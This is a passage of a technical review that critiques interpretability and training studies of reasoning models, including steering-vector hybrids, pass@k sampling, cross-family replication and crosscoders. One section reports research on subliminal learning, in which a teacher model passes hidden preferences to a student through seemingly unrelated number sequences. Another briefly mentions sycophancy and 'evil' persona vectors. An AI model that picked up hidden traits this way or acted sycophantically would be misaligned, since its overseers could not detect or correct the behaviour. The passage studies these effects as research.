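| Medium | 12 | 14 |
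| Small | 19 | 20 |
| Negligible | 23 | 41 |

On one dataset, 77 of the 100 features responded to the words alone, and on the other, 59 did. Across all the models, the share ranged from 45% to 90%. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and kept the largest effect for each feature.

They then asked Gemini 3 Pro to find counterexamples for 248 features that had not responded. For each feature, it wrote text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning traces so that they barely activated it. None of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic style.

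They also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a reasoning trace contributes one constant cue, such as the word "wait", and a varied part of average size $b$, spread evenly over $m$ directions. In their simplified model, an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps at most this share of the varied part's squared length:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt m}{2b}.$$

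With $\lambda/b=0.2$, the limit is 48% for 100 directions and 0.3% for 900. The cue survives much more easily because it lies along a single direction. Sparse dictionaries may therefore capture the vocabulary of reasoning more readily than the reasoning itself, even when the model represents both.

The test is very strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a paraphrase that removes "wait, let me check" may remove the self-correction too. A useful control would be to run the same procedure on features for something uncontroversial, such as French text. If those also failed, the result of zero out of 248 would be weak evidence about reasoning. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features and leave open whether models represent reasoning across many features at once.

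These were not crosscoder or adapter features, so the results don't directly refute the interpretation of the Qwen models' feature as self-reflection. But GPT-4o-mini labelled that feature from text that activated it, which can't show whether the feature tracks self-reflection or the words that usually accompany it. Inserting "wait" into ordinary web text, and removing it from real self-corrections, would show which one it tracks.

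## Rebuilding the distilled model from its parent

Researchers can remove features from a distilled model to see which ones it relies on, or they can add a few simple components, such as vectors, to the parent and measure how much of the distilled model's performance this restores. If a handful of vectors is enough, training probably redirected abilities the parent already had, because so few vectors can encode little new ability. If the vectors fall short, training may have added something the parent lacked, or the vectors may have been too few, too simple or poorly trained.

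A successful rebuild can also mislead. If the trained model is used to choose where the vectors are added, those choices may give the parent some of the trained model's ability in addition to the effect of the vectors.

### How the hybrid model works

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* calls its version of this approach constructive model diffing. It divides the difference between a parent and a reasoning model into mechanisms, which are single steps such as restating the question or doing a calculation, and heuristics for when to take each step. The hybrid model combines steering vectors in the parent, which represent the mechanisms, with a classifier, which represents the heuristics.

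The researchers first build a taxonomy of reasoning behaviours. They average a reasoning model's hidden states over each sentence of its traces and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The autoencoder has only 5 to 50 features, with three active per sentence, so each feature acts as a category. A language model then names each category from example sentences. The paper's first version, from October 2025, used 430,122 sentences from responses to 12,102 exam questions. By the researchers' own scoring, 10 to 20 categories describe the traces reasonably well. Most have names like "Arithmetic Computation" or "Problem Decomposition", but one small model's taxonomy includes "Legal Findings and Conclusions", which describes subject matter more than a reasoning mechanism.

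The next step is to train one vector per category. In the 2026 version, the parent reads the reasoning model's solutions, and the researchers mark each token where the parent's most probable next token differs from the actual one. The autoencoder assigns each of these positions to a category. Training then adjusts the vectors, and a small network that sets their strength, to make the actual next token more probable. At position $p$ with category $c$, the parent's hidden state becomes

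$$h'_p=h_p+\alpha(h_p,c)\,v_c,$$

where $v_c$ is the category's vector and $\alpha\ge 0$ its strength. The parent's own weights never change.

When the hybrid answers a question, the parent generates the text and the reasoning model processes the same text. The autoencoder assigns the reasoning model's hidden state to a category, and the matching vector is applied to the parent. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the hybrids steered between 5% and 23% of tokens on average. In one example, a 32B hybrid solved a problem that the parent alone got wrong, which asked for the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from 0 to 1. The hybrid first reached 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried other values and found the correct answer, 17.

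A successful hybrid therefore shows only that the parent can carry out a step when the reasoning model selects it.

### Calculating the gap recovered

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{hybrid}}-A_{\text{parent}}}{A_{\text{trained}}-A_{\text{parent}}}.$$

The table gives the 2026 results on MATH500 for two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one by distillation from R1 and one by RL.

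| | Distilled model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 61.0% | 61.1% |
| Hybrid | 66.4% | 81.8% |
| Trained model | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| Gap recovered | 5.4 / 36.5 = 15% | 20.7 / 34.7 = 60% |

With 500 questions, each recovery figure has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The two gaps are nearly equal, which makes the percentages easy to compare.

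The recovery ratio becomes unreliable when the distilled model and its parent have similar scores. In the first version, the distilled 32B model scored 94.8% on GSM8K, its parent 92.6% and the hybrid 94.4%. The hybrid therefore recovered 1.8 of the 2.2 points, or 82%. That is nine questions out of eleven if the test had 500 questions, as the percentages suggest. At 1.5B, the distilled model and the hybrid both scored 80.8%, below the parent's 83.8%. For this case the formula would give 100% even though the hybrid did worse than the parent, but the paper lists the recovery as 0%.

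### Distilled and RL-trained models compared

The 2026 version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* covers nine reasoning models. Four are DeepSeek's distilled models (Qwen 1.5B, 14B and 32B, and the 8B Llama). Another four, from 0.5B to 32B, come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applies RL directly to pretrained Qwen2.5 models. The ninth is QwQ-32B. Over three sets of mathematics problems, the paper reports an average recovery of 11% for the distilled models and 76% for the RL-trained ones. The twelve separate results for the distilled models average closer to 8.5%, which is still far below the RL-trained figure.

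The conclusion is that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms its parent already has, while distillation changes the mechanisms themselves. QwQ-32B is hard to classify because the conference abstract counts it among five RL-trained models, but the paper's appendix lists its training as a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and RL.

The two averages also come from models with different parents. At 1.5B, the distilled model comes from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the RL-trained one from the general Qwen2.5-1.5B. The 8B and 14B models are all distilled, and the 0.5B and 7B models are all RL-trained. A distilled and a purely RL-trained model share a parent only at 32B, so the comparison between 15% and 60% is better evidence than the averages.

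### The first version's opposite conclusion about distillation

The October 2025 version of the same paper suggested that distillation "may primarily be teaching smaller models *when*" to use their reasoning strategies. In that version, the hybrids recovered more than half of the gap on MATH500 for the larger distilled models. The table compares the two versions' results for the distilled 32B model.

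| MATH500 | First version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 59.4% | 61.0% |
| Hybrid | 74.6% | 66.4% |
| Distilled model | 86.0% | 97.5% |
| Gap recovered | 57% | 15% |

Both versions used the same parent and the same distilled model, so the fall in recovery from 57% to 15% must come from the method. Most of the fall comes from the weaker hybrid. The distilled model's higher score explains little of it, because the 2026 recovery would still be only 22% if that model had scored 86.0% instead of 97.5%.

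The researchers changed several things at once, including the training problems, the prompt and the way the hybrid sets the strength of each vector. In the first version, the hybrid tried several strengths at each steered token and kept the candidate to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. It had six candidates for the 32B models and up to 50 for the smaller ones, because there it also varied how many earlier tokens to steer. Widening the search from 6 to 50 candidates raised recovery on GSM8K from 37% to 56% for the 8B Llama, and on MATH500 from 39% to 58% for the 14B model.

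A wider search may simply find better strengths, but it also gives the reasoning model more influence over the text. A choice among six candidates can carry up to $\log_2 6\approx 2.6$ bits, so 60 choices can carry about 155 bits, while a three-digit answer takes only 10 bits to specify. The real amount is smaller because different strengths often lead to the same token. Still, information about the answers could come through the selection, which weakens the first version's argument that 15 vectors hold too little information to supply them.

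The 2026 version avoids most of this problem because the small network sets the strength from the parent's hidden state. That makes its high recovery for RL-trained models more convincing. It also means that some of the earlier success with distilled models may have come from the reasoning model's choices.

In the first version, recovery also generally rose with size. On MATH500 it was 18% for the distilled 1.5B model and 4% for the 8B Llama, compared with 58% at 14B and 57% at 32B. The researchers suggest that smaller models have less clean steering directions. But the 8B model is the only Llama, and the 1.5B model's parent is specialized for mathematics, so model family and the parent's specialization vary along with size.

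#### What the ablations separate

The hybrid in the first version also used a general vector, which the researchers trained on whole reasoning traces to capture the style the traces share. They tested each component with Qwen2.5-32B as the parent and QwQ-32B as the reasoning model. The last column shows the results of applying the recovery formula to the MATH500 scores.

| Condition | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
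|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector plus random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector plus category vectors chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

The full hybrid gains about 7 points over random choice, which supports the claim that it matters which vector is applied and when. But the general vector recovers well over half of the gap without any timing, so much of what the hybrid restored could be a general tendency to write like a reasoning model.

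The random vectors all had length 1, so they are a fair control only if the trained vectors had similar lengths.

The parent's score also adds uncertainty. On the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4% here and 59.4% in the comparison with the distilled model. Using 63.4% as the parent's score in that comparison would lower the distilled model's recovery from 57% to 50%.

### Whether low recovery means new mechanisms

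The 2026 paper acknowledges that low recovery may reflect the limits of its optimisation. Several details make this a serious possibility for the distilled models.

The researchers trained the vectors on solutions cut off at 2,048 tokens, about a third of the average length of DeepSeek's mathematics samples. Their problems may need shorter solutions than DeepSeek's, but the vectors were probably still trained on only part of many distilled traces, with few late checks and corrections. The cutoff would remove less from the solutions of a model that writes more briefly.

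Length also matters when the hybrid writes. If steering had a 0.05% chance per token of sending the solution irrecoverably wrong, a 1,000-token solution would avoid this 61% of the time, and a 5,000-token solution only 8%. The same imperfect vectors could then look adequate for a model that writes short solutions and useless for one that writes long ones.

In some hybrids, the steering was also concentrated in a few of the available categories. For the distilled 14B model, two categories accounted for 99% of the steering on MATH500, and one of them, restating the problem, accounted for 82%. It would be surprising if restating the problem could by itself recover the advantage of a strong reasoning model. By comparison, the three most common categories for the RL-trained 32B model covered only 58%.

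High recovery can have other explanations too. The parent and the hybrid received only the question, while the reasoning models also received instructions to work step by step and put the answer in a box, so some of the gap may come from the prompt. For the smallest RL-trained model, 28% of the steering on MATH500 was in a category for announcing the final answer. Steering the parent to state its answer clearly will raise its score even if its reasoning doesn't improve.

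The choice of prompt could change the result substantially. Suppose worked examples in the prompt raised the 32B parent to 70% on MATH500 without any steering, and the hybrids' scores did not change. Recovery for the RL-trained model would fall from 60% to (81.8 − 70) / (95.8 − 70), or 46%. The distilled model's hybrid, at 66.4%, would score below its parent.

The visible steps may also be the wrong thing to restore. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that reasoning models often succeed by recovering from a failed step. On some tasks they did so two to three times as often as instruct models, though on LogiQA2, a logic test, the instruct models recovered more often. When the researchers detected no failure, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time. To recover, a model has to notice the error, find its source and redo the work, and a vector that triggers one type of sentence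 may not produce that whole sequence.

Even if the hybrids were as good as possible, the matched 32B models would differ in more than the training method. Only the distilled model had a teacher, and the two models' problems and output lengths also differ. Low recovery could mean that distillation added knowledge or R1's writing style, either of which could be hard to rebuild with a few vectors. The steering frequency on MATH500 fits this explanation, since the distilled model's hybrid steered 23% of tokens but recovered much less than the RL-trained model's hybrid, which steered 12%.

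Testing two more models would help explain the distilled model's low recovery. The first is Qwen2.5-32B after supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions written by the RL-trained model. If its hybrid also recovered about 60%, the distilled model's low recovery would probably be due to R1's text rather than to supervised training. The second is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same parent. If its hybrid recovered as little as the distilled model's, low recovery would not be specific to reasoning distillation.

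### Single vectors and rank-1 adapters

An even simpler addition is one constant vector per layer, applied at every token. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained such vectors with RL while keeping the original weights fixed. The resulting models matched the accuracy of fully RL-tuned models on mathematics, across a range of parents. For an 8B Llama with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, this means training 131,072 numbers (32 × 4,096), or 0.0016% of the model.

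This is good evidence that RL on mathematics can work largely by redirecting what the parent already does. It also complicates the idea that reasoning models mainly learn *when* to use their mechanisms, because a constant vector doesn't specify when to use them. But later layers may respond to the vector differently in different contexts, so the parent could supply the timing.

Some of the effect is surprisingly simple. In their follow-up study of RL-trained vectors, Sinii and colleagues found that the vector at the last layer acts mostly on the first token of the answer and makes words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. The vector one layer earlier leaves attention largely unchanged and makes words that describe a process and symbols that structure the text more likely. Starting an answer in an orderly way may be enough to get the parent to write a solution it was already capable of writing.

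A rank-1 adapter is slightly more flexible. It adds to a weight matrix $W$ the product of two vectors, $ba^\top$, so that

$$(W+ba^\top)h=Wh+(a\cdot h)\,b.$$

The adapter adds the direction $b$ with a strength that depends on how far the hidden state points along $a$, so it can learn when to act. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it uses 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* cites a result in which rank-1 adapters recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance, but it doesn't state whether they were trained with RL or on distilled traces. The result would agree with Sinii and colleagues' findings if the adapters were trained with RL. If they were trained on distilled traces, it would be evidence that a small addition can capture much of what reasoning distillation does, and the hybrids' low recovery would look more like a weakness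 of their vectors.

The transcoder adapters described earlier recover much of a distilled model's gain, but they add far more to the model. A more direct test would be to train one vector per layer on R1's traces, train another set with RL from the same parent, and compare both with full training on the same data.

### What the parent can solve in many attempts

Repeated sampling avoids the need to build anything. If the parent solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it can already produce a solution, and training may only have made success more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. From $n$ attempts at a problem, of which $c$ are correct, they estimate it as

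$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and average over problems. The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With one correct answer in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt has a pass@128 of about 92%, so the measure gives a lot of credit for rare successes.

Their RL results show why a single attempt can mislead. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's scores during RL training on one set of mathematics problems, measured on a separate test set from the same source.

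| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the success rate of a single attempt, but the share of problems solved at least once fell. On AIME 2024, the parent solved 23 of 30 problems in repeated sampling, and another RL-trained version of it solved 19, all of which the parent also solved. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind rare correct answers and found that most of these problems had at least one valid solution, so lucky guesses don't explain the pattern.

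One study compared DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B model with its actual parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and with an RL-trained model and an instruct model built from the same parent. The distilled model's pass@k stayed clearly above the parent's throughout the tested range of k. The study concludes that distillation, unlike RL, can introduce new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

The choice of models is good because it includes the parent and two siblings. However, the evidence for distillation comes from one model, whose results Yue and colleagues present as a curve without numerical scores. A higher curve also doesn't show that the parent can't solve the extra problems. If the parent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 90% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts. Distillation might have raised a very small probability of success instead of creating a new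 ability.

Counting attempts also favours the model that writes more. If the distilled model uses 6,000 tokens per attempt and the parent uses 600, ten attempts by the parent use as many tokens as one by the distilled model. Plotting success against total tokens as well would be fairer. The distilled model might also solve extra problems because DeepSeek's samples taught it new mathematics, which would expand what it can solve without changing how it reasons.

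The sampling result agrees with the 2026 hybrid result that distillation has an effect that RL has to a lesser degree. This agreement is useful because the methods are so different, but both studies rely on DeepSeek's distilled models, so both leave it unclear what in the training data was responsible.

Another test by Yue and colleagues could help narrow it down. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text, and found that the parent was already likely to write the RL-trained model's answers to two AIME problems. The same test on the distilled model's correct traces would probably give high perplexity simply because R1's style is unfamiliar to the parent. A researcher could rewrite the traces in the parent's style, keep every mathematical step, and measure the parent's perplexity again. Steps that were still improbable would be better candidates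 for something distillation added.

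## Repeating the comparison on other model families

The hybrid and sampling results both depend on models that DeepSeek distilled, and many other findings come from a single pair of models. Repeating a comparison on a second model family tests whether the effect depends on one architecture, one tokenizer or one body of pretraining text. If distillation changes Llama and Qwen models in the same way, the cause is unlikely to be how Llama's tokenizer splits numbers or what Meta put in its pretraining data. Switching families changes all three at once, though, so if the effect disappears, the comparison alone won't show which one mattered.

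Each family also needs its own control. Suppose a probe scores 60% on Llama's instruct model, 70% on the distilled Llama and 80% on a distilled Qwen model. The distilled Qwen model is 20 points above the Llama instruct model, which looks like a stronger version of the same effect. But if Qwen's own instruct model scores 78%, only 2 of those points separate the two Qwen models:

$$\underbrace{80-60}_{\text{across families}}=\underbrace{(80-78)}_{\text{between the Qwen models}}+\underbrace{(78-60)}_{\text{between the instruct models}}.$$

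### Counting pairs instead of questions

A thousand questions put to one pair are a thousand measurements of a single case of training. Suppose the effect of distillation varies between pairs with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{pair}}$ and between questions with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{item}}$. With $P$ pairs and $n$ different questions for each, the average effect has a standard error of

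$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{pair}}^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{Pn}}.$$

If $\sigma_{\text{pair}}$ is 5 points and $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ is 40, testing one pair on 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 5.2 points, and using 10,000 questions only reduces it to 5.0. Testing four pairs on 250 questions each gives 2.8. A confidence interval from resampling questions omits $\sigma_{\text{pair}}$, so it applies to the tested pair and not to reasoning distillation in general.

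Few studies have enough pairs to estimate $\sigma_{\text{pair}}$, but a sign test needs only the direction of the effect in each pair. If distillation had no consistent effect, each pair would be equally likely to show a difference in either direction. The probability that all pairs would show the predicted direction is then $(1/2)^4=1/16$, or about 6%, for four pairs and 1/32, or about 3%, for five. Four pairs therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold even if they all agree. If the researcher made no prediction in advance, agreement in either direction would count, and both probabilities would double.

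These probabilities hold only if the pairs are independent. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that something the pairs share, such as their training data, sets the direction for all of them, and that otherwise each goes its own way. The probability that four pairs all go in the predicted direction is then

$$\frac{q}{2}+\frac{1-q}{16},$$

which is 28% for $q=0.5$.

DeepSeek's distilled models are far from independent because they share a teacher, a set of training samples and most of a training recipe. Agreement between the distilled Llama and a distilled Qwen model is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the student's family, but it reveals little about whether other traces would have the same effect. The Llama replication in *Reasoning as State Transition* has this limit. OLMo 3 also changes the data, so its 32B Think model, in which Liu and Sreedhar found a low lure rate, is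 a broader test than another DeepSeek student would have been. The source models for the Think traces are still worth checking, since public reasoning datasets often include text from R1.

A flaw in the experiment can also produce the same result in a second family. In the first version of the *CogBias* probing test, probes separated biased from neutral prompts with over 99% accuracy in both a Llama and a Qwen model. But only the neutral prompts opened with an instruction to think carefully, and the probes were detecting that instruction. The researchers became suspicious partly because accuracy was near perfect even at the start of the network, where a model has done little processing. They rewrote the prompts so that both kinds contained guidance of the same form.

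The table lists possible replications, with the rival explanations that each helps to rule out.

| Replication | Helps rule out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More questions for the same pair | Luck in the choice of questions | Anything specific to the pair |
| Same parent and traces, new random seed | Luck in the training run | Family, traces and recipe |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 14B, with Qwen2.5-14B and its instruct model | Llama's architecture, tokenizer and pretraining text | R1's traces and DeepSeek's recipe |
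| OLMo 3's pretrained and supervised Think checkpoints | All of the above, plus DeepSeek's dataset and recipe | Subject, format and length of reasoning traces in general |
| Same parent, traces from two teachers | One teacher's style | The student's family |
| Parents from two families, same traces and recipe | Differences in data between the families | Anything specific to those traces |
| A distilled model from a new family, without a partner | Nothing by itself | Family and training change together |

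The 14B Qwen pair is a better choice than the 7B one because its parent is a general model. Researchers who can train their own models could combine two of the designs by training a Llama parent and a Qwen parent on traces from each of two teachers, for four runs in total. This separates the effect of the model family from that of the teacher.

### Whether a teacher passes on hidden traits

Two students of R1 might also agree because of something in R1's text that no reader would notice. A model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and co-authors. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too.

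Cloud and co-authors attributed this transfer to shared starting weights. When teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student a step towards the teacher's outputs on any text also tends to move it towards the teacher's other behaviour. They found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights. If this explanation is right, R1 could not pass hidden traits to either Llama or Qwen, because neither started from the same weights as R1.

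*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that a common origin makes transfer from teacher to student much stronger but isn't necessary. The experiments used many versions of small pretrained models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. Some versions share their starting weights but saw the training data in a different order, and others share the order but not the weights. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to favour an animal, then trained students on number sequences that the teachers wrote. Control students trained on numbers from the unmodified models. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those students.

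| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

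Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce (p = 0.00005, the lowest value that 20,000 random shuffles can give). The medians exclude students that failed to beat every control, so the typical effect across families is smaller than 2.5 points.

The OLMo models also behaved differently from the Pythia ones. When the pretraining text differed, 37% of OLMo students beat every control, whether or not they shared the teacher's starting weights. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that were equally frequent but unrelated to the prompt or to each other. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Preferences therefore transferred in both families, but the transfer seems to have depended more on the order or context of the numbers in OLMo. A behavioural effect of distillation could likewise replicate in a second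 family that produces it in a different way.

DeepSeek's students, like Tang and colleagues', trained on text written by the teacher and don't share its origin, so hidden transfer from R1 is probably weak. But these experiments used only numbers as data and models of about a billion parameters or fewer, so they can't set a limit on hidden transfer to 8B models trained on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning traces. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers. If two of R1's students agree, R1's visible style seems a likelier reason than hidden transfer, and changing the teacher would test for both.

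### Why raw vectors can't be compared across families

The cosine between reasoning vectors from two different model families is almost meaningless. Random directions in $D$ dimensions have cosines near 0, with a spread of about $1/\sqrt D$ (0.016 for the 8B Llama). Two models that represented a concept identically, but with their dimensions in an unrelated order, would give a cosine in the same range.

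*CogBias* reports a mean cosine of 0.010 between the bias directions of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and concludes that the two models represent bias near-orthogonally. Both models have 8,192 dimensions, so the cosine between random directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.011. We would expect a mean this close to zero whether or not the models encode bias similarly, because nothing aligns their coordinates. For the same reason, the chance-level accuracy of probes moved between the models is also expected in either case.

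Three of the four types of bias had cosines between −0.003 and 0.006, and the fourth, judgement biases, had 0.039. That is over three times the expected spread, but a few very large dimensions in each vector could produce such a value by coincidence. One can check this by shuffling the dimensions of one vector many times and counting how often the cosine reaches 0.039.

Comparing effects across families avoids the problem. A researcher trains a probe or steering vector separately in each family, measures how much distillation changes the result, and compares those changes with each family's own noise floor. *CogBias* makes a similar comparison using steering. Bias fell along similar curves in one Llama and one Qwen model as steering strength increased (r = 0.62), and *CogBias* interprets this as evidence of a shared functional organisation. However, the 248 points in the correlation come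 from only these two models, and any two curves that fall steadily will correlate.

The paper's own control weakens the interpretation further. At one fixed strength, the learned directions lowered the bias score by 0.12 on average and random directions by 0.11. None of the eight comparisons between them was statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three. If the two kinds of direction were equally good, the learned ones would do better in at least five of eight comparisons 36% of the time by chance. The similar curves may therefore show only that both models respond to disturbance in a similar way. This also casts doubt on whether the 26% to 32% reductions in bias came from the bias directions.

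### Learning a map between two families

A researcher who does want to compare directions has to learn a mapping between the models first. The simplest is a linear map, fitted to predict one model's hidden states from the other's on the same text. If $h$ is a Llama hidden state, its predicted Qwen counterpart is $Ah+c$, where $A$ is a matrix and $c$ a constant vector. Suppose distillation changes the Llama hidden state by $\delta$. The constant cancels, so the corresponding change in Qwen's coordinates is

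$$\big(A(h+\delta)+c\big)-(Ah+c)=A\delta,$$

and the researcher can compare $A\delta$ with the change that distillation actually caused in Qwen.

It is best to fit the map on the two pretrained models, so that it can't absorb part of the effect of distillation. For the 8B Llama, the fit needs well over 4,096 tokens of text. As with a probe, only the map's accuracy on new text is informative. Even a good map can make unrelated vectors look alike, because it tends to send many different inputs towards the few directions in which the hidden states vary most. Passing the change from instruction tuning, or from an unrelated fine-tune, through the same map would show how large a cosine to expect from any training.

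*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses a more flexible method, a crosscoder that learns 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and reserves a small part of the dictionary for each model alone (5% in the main version). A reserved feature has no direction in the other model, which counters the tendency of ordinary crosscoders to favour shared features. Because the two tokenizers split text differently, the method must match up tokens before comparing the models' hidden states.

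To translate the sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen, the researchers found the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged those features' Qwen directions, giving closer features more weight. No single feature matched the vector well (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the transfer didn't simply copy an existing crosscoder feature. The persona vectors for "evil" and "hallucinating" were even less similar to any single feature.

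They then tested whether the reserved features were exclusive to one model. They fitted a separate linear map between the models, used it to transfer each feature's direction to the other model, and steered both models with that direction. A language model rated how similar the resulting texts were. The reserved features got the highest exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder. The shared features of the two crosscoders, a useful control, scored almost identically. But a feature can also fail to transfer because the map is inaccurate in that direction, so a high score doesn't prove that the other model lacks the feature.

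One of the features reserved for Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering it changed Qwen's answers on 30 test prompts and had almost no effect on Llama. The feature appeared in all three crosscoder training runs, each with a different random seed, while a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in two. Most reserved features didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In simulated data, the new method found more of the truly exclusive features but usually produced more false positives. The researchers recommend using it to screen for features, then testing those features by steering.

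The paper reports a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and describes this as a replication in a separate model. But DeepSeek built that model on the pretrained Qwen3-8B, so the feature could come from pretraining that both models share. The paper makes no claim about whether its features come from pretraining or post-training. A study of distillation can therefore use a map between families only to compare two effects, and it still needs a matched pair to measure each one.

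### A difference in depth between Qwen and Llama

Results sometimes appear to conflict across model families that were also trained differently. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder at every layer of several reasoning models. At each layer they selected the five features most active during written reasoning relative to direct answers. In Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 32B, the activity of these features rose sharply in about the last quarter of the layers. In DeepSeek's distilled 8B and 70B Llama models, it rose only in the last few layers.

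They credit pretraining, and suggest that Qwen's parent models had already seen more text with habits such as verification and backtracking. This is plausible, but post-training also differed. Alibaba post-trained the Qwen3 models with its own data and methods, while DeepSeek distilled the Llama models. The comparison doesn't include DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. If their reasoning features also appeared only in the last few layers, DeepSeek's training would be a better explanation than the model family. The contrast with direct answers may also differ between the two sets of models, since Qwen3 has a built-in setting for answering without a reasoning trace and DeepSeek's distilled models don't.

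Zhang, Ding and colleagues also found that hidden states were unusually long at the layers where the reasoning features were active. They shrank some of the longest hidden states in the last quarter of the layers to a tenth of their length and compared this with shrinking randomly chosen ones. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K when they shrank 5% of the hidden states at each of these layers.

| | Qwen3-8B | Distilled Llama 8B |
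|---|---|---|
| No change | 95.9% | 88.3% |
| Random hidden states shrunk | 75.6% | 85.9% |
| Longest hidden states shrunk | 45.0% | 80.1% |

They suggest that interventions affect Llama less because its reasoning features emerge late. But Qwen was also much more sensitive to random changes, losing 20 points where Llama lost 2. Shrinking the longest hidden states lowered Qwen's score by a further 31 points and Llama's by a further 6, which makes the effect look stronger in Qwen. But the total loss was 2.5 times the random loss in Qwen and 3.4 times in Llama. Which family appears more affected can depend on whether one subtracts the control or divides by it, so a researcher should choose the scale before looking at the results.

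### Random rewards and the choice of parent

The best-known difference between families concerns RL. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained models with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether the answer was correct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or became worse.

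A study of Qwen alone could have credited the whole gain from correct rewards to feedback about correctness. Random rewards produced about three quarters of it, so the control within Qwen was as important as the second family. The review describes three competing explanations:

- **Clipping.** RL algorithms limit the size of each update, and this limit may amplify habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code.
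- **Contamination.** Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Model strength.** The bias from clipping may be too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards.

*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

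In a replication in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards again helped the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its instruct version gained very little, so the effect varies within the Qwen family. The Llama model in this comparison was also an instruct model, so part of the apparent difference between families may come from comparing pretrained with instruct checkpoints.

The prompt format matters too. Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the pretrained models' accuracy, which left more room for training to improve it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that Qwen-Math's starting score depends heavily on prompt format. Format isn't the whole explanation, because *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that random rewards still helped the pretrained Qwen models and eventually harmed Llama.

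*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides evidence that the starting checkpoint matters more than the model family. Two checkpoints trained on identical answers with identical random rewards changed by different amounts. In another test, the researchers replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens. For OLMo 2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the results of training differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The researchers suggest that random updates can strengthen useful behaviour if the prompt already brings it out in the starting model.

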